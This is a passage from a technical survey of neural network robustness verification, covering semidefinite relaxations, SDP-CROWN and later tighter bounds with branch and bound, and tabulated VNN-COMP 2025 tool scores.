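where t is the correct class. The minimum selects the wrong class that comes closest to beating the correct one, so it equals the smallest of the separate minima. The products qⱼfⱼ make the problem non-convex, but an SDP relaxation can represent products with its own variables. Multiplying pairs of valid linear inequalities gives further constraints on these variables. Using a single program leaves time to include more of them.

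Boyer and colleagues also remove stable neurons to shrink the matrices. They drop neurons that are always off and replace those that are always on with linear functions of earlier values. However, replacing the always-on neurons creates products between layers that aren't neighbours, which the small matrices don't contain. They bound those products with linear inequalities, which can loosen the relaxation.

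The table compares their method with an earlier layer-by-layer SDP that solves one program per wrong class. It gives the number of correctly classified images that each method certified and the average time per image:

| Network | ε | One SDP for all classes | One SDP per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, layers of 100 neurons | 0.026 | 25 of 96 (5,896 s) | 41 of 96 (559 s) |
| MNIST, layers of 200 neurons | 0.015 | 71 of 100 (5,054 s) | 56 of 100 (906 s) |
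| CIFAR-100, fully connected | 0.001 | 121 of 139 (2,091 s) | 72,136 s for the one image tried |

With ten classes, the combined program took longer on both networks and certified fewer images on the smaller one. It is more useful with CIFAR-100, where a separate program for each class would mean up to 99 programs per image. Even there it takes about 35 minutes per image, which is fast only for an SDP method. The CIFAR-100 network also classified only 139 of the 1,000 images tried correctly.

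### Semidefinite bounds inside bound propagation

SDP-CROWN takes a different route. It uses a small semidefinite argument to improve the linear bounds of each layer, then propagates them as usual.

The method targets a weakness of bound propagation on ℓ₂ balls. Ordinary bound propagation gives each neuron its own range, which amounts to enclosing a ball in a box. In n dimensions, the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or about 55 times as far for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs.

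Suppose the input set of the two-neuron network is the disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1. Each pre-activation then lies in [−√2, √2], and the two upper lines give

h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + √2,

so f is at least 0.08. But z₁² + z₂² = 2(x₁² + x₂²) ≤ 2, which means that both pre-activations can't be √2 at once. SDP-CROWN uses this joint limit to reduce the constant from √2 to 1. The new inequality, h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1, gives the exact minimum of 0.5.

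For a general layer, let c be the coefficients of the ReLU outputs in the backward pass, and let the pre-activations lie in a ball with centre ẑ and radius ρ. Chiu and colleagues (2025) prove that, for any slopes g and any λ > 0,

cᵀReLU(z) ≥ gᵀz − ½[λ(ρ² − ‖ẑ‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ],

where φᵢ is the smallest of cᵢ − gᵢ − λẑᵢ, gᵢ + λẑᵢ and 0. In the example, c = (−1, −1), g = (−½, −½), ẑ = 0 and ρ = √2, so ‖φ‖² = ½. Setting λ = ½ gives the best constant, −1, while λ = 1 gives −1.25, which is looser but still valid. The number λ is the only new parameter for each layer, and gradient ascent can optimize it together with the slopes.

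This small change has a large effect on ConvLarge. At an ℓ₂ radius of 8/255, SDP-CROWN certified 63.5% of 200 images, taking an average of 73 seconds per image, while α-CROWN certified 2.5% and BICCOS 6.0%. PGD attacks gave an upper bound of 72.5%. ConvLarge is about as large as the CIFAR-10 network in the DeepSplit test, so semidefinite reasoning can be practical at that size if the verifier doesn't solve the full SDP.

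However, the choice of networks favours SDP-CROWN. Chiu and colleagues retrained all of them to have a small Lipschitz constant, a limit on how far the output can move for a given change in the input. A much simpler method, which computes such a limit by multiplying the largest stretch factors of the layers, certified 47.5% in about a second. That is still 16 points below SDP-CROWN, but it shows that the poor results of α-CROWN and BICCOS come largely from their handling of ℓ₂ balls. On the small MNIST network, SDP-CROWN certified 32.5%, less than β-CROWN and far less than the full SDP. These results do not show how SDP-CROWN would compare with DeepSplit on ℓ∞ perturbations.

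#### Keeping the shape of each layer's values

The method works less well on networks without this special training. A linear layer generally turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid, which SDP-CROWN encloses in an ellipsoid aligned with the coordinate axes. For example, let z₁ = x₁ + 0.1x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − 0.1x₂ on the unit disc. The true values form a thin ellipse along the diagonal, and z₁ − z₂ never exceeds 0.2. The enclosing shape is a disc of radius √2, which allows a difference of 2.

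Chiu and colleagues (2026) keep z = Wx + b in the constraint, which preserves the tilt. Enforcing the resulting semidefinite condition exactly would be too slow, so they replace it with a stricter one based on the sums of absolute values in each row of a matrix. Meeting the stricter condition guarantees that the bound is valid. For a convolution, most entries of this matrix are zero because distant pixels don't appear in the same window, and a GPU can compute the nonzero entries in parallel. The method also optimizes the slopes freely instead of taking them from α-CROWN.

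It can run inside branch and bound, with one additional multiplier for each split. To save time, the verifier computes the most expensive term once for the original problem and keeps it fixed for all the cases, which is safe because the bound holds for any multipliers. Certified accuracy on 200 images was:

| Network | PGD limit | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | New bounds | New bounds with branch and bound |
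|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, small Lipschitz constant | 72.5% | 6% | 63.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A, PGD-trained | 63.5% | 13.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% |
| MNIST CNN-small, PGD-trained | 98.5% | 3.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% |

On the two PGD-trained networks, multiplying the layers' stretch factors certified no images, so the new results don't depend on a small Lipschitz constant. They also show that branch and bound becomes useful again once the initial bounds are tight enough. On ConvLarge, branch and bound added 2.5 points to α-CROWN's result in the earlier tests and 4 points to the result from the new bounds, leaving it 2 points below the PGD limit.

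### Results from VNN-COMP 2025

VNN-COMP tests verifiers on machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. The organizers then scale the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which makes 1,600 the maximum for the 16 benchmarks of the regular track. Kaulen and colleagues report the following results for 2025:

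| Tool | Score | Properties reported true | Main approach | LP solver named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,493 | Bound propagation with branch and bound | Gurobi, for some benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,382 | Logical search over neuron cases | Gurobi |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,074 | Zonotopes with branch and bound | None |
| CORA | 987.2 | 926 | Zonotopes with splitting | None |
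| NNV | 796.4 | 747 | Layer-by-layer reachable sets | None |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 810 | Layer-by-layer reachable sets | GLPK or Gurobi |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,122 | Sampling, without a proof | None |

α,β-CROWN also found 1,082 counterexamples and gave no incorrect answers. Its developers proposed four of the 16 regular benchmarks, which may have helped a little, but a lead across such varied networks is hard to explain that way. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the best tools are converging on GPU-based bound propagation inside branch and bound.

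None of the seven tool descriptions mentions solving linear programs by operator splitting. The tools that name an LP solver use Gurobi or GLPK, and α,β-CROWN uses exact mixed-integer programming only on smaller networks. The benchmarks also limit how much a verifier can gain by only tightening the initial bound. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the proposers removed images that basic CROWN could verify, so most of the remaining problems need more than a small improvement in the bound.

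The scoring also makes sound bounds essential, because one wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones. Every problem in the SoundnessBench benchmark has a counterexample, and the proposers designed some of them to be hard for standard attacks to find. A verifier that reported DeepSplit's objective value before convergence could lose points there, whereas the repaired dual bound would avoid this error apart from rounding. Because of rounding, some counterexamples in the competition violated a property on one machine but not on another, so the organizers also computed scores with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. With that tolerance, α,β-CROWN had the best score on every regular benchmark.
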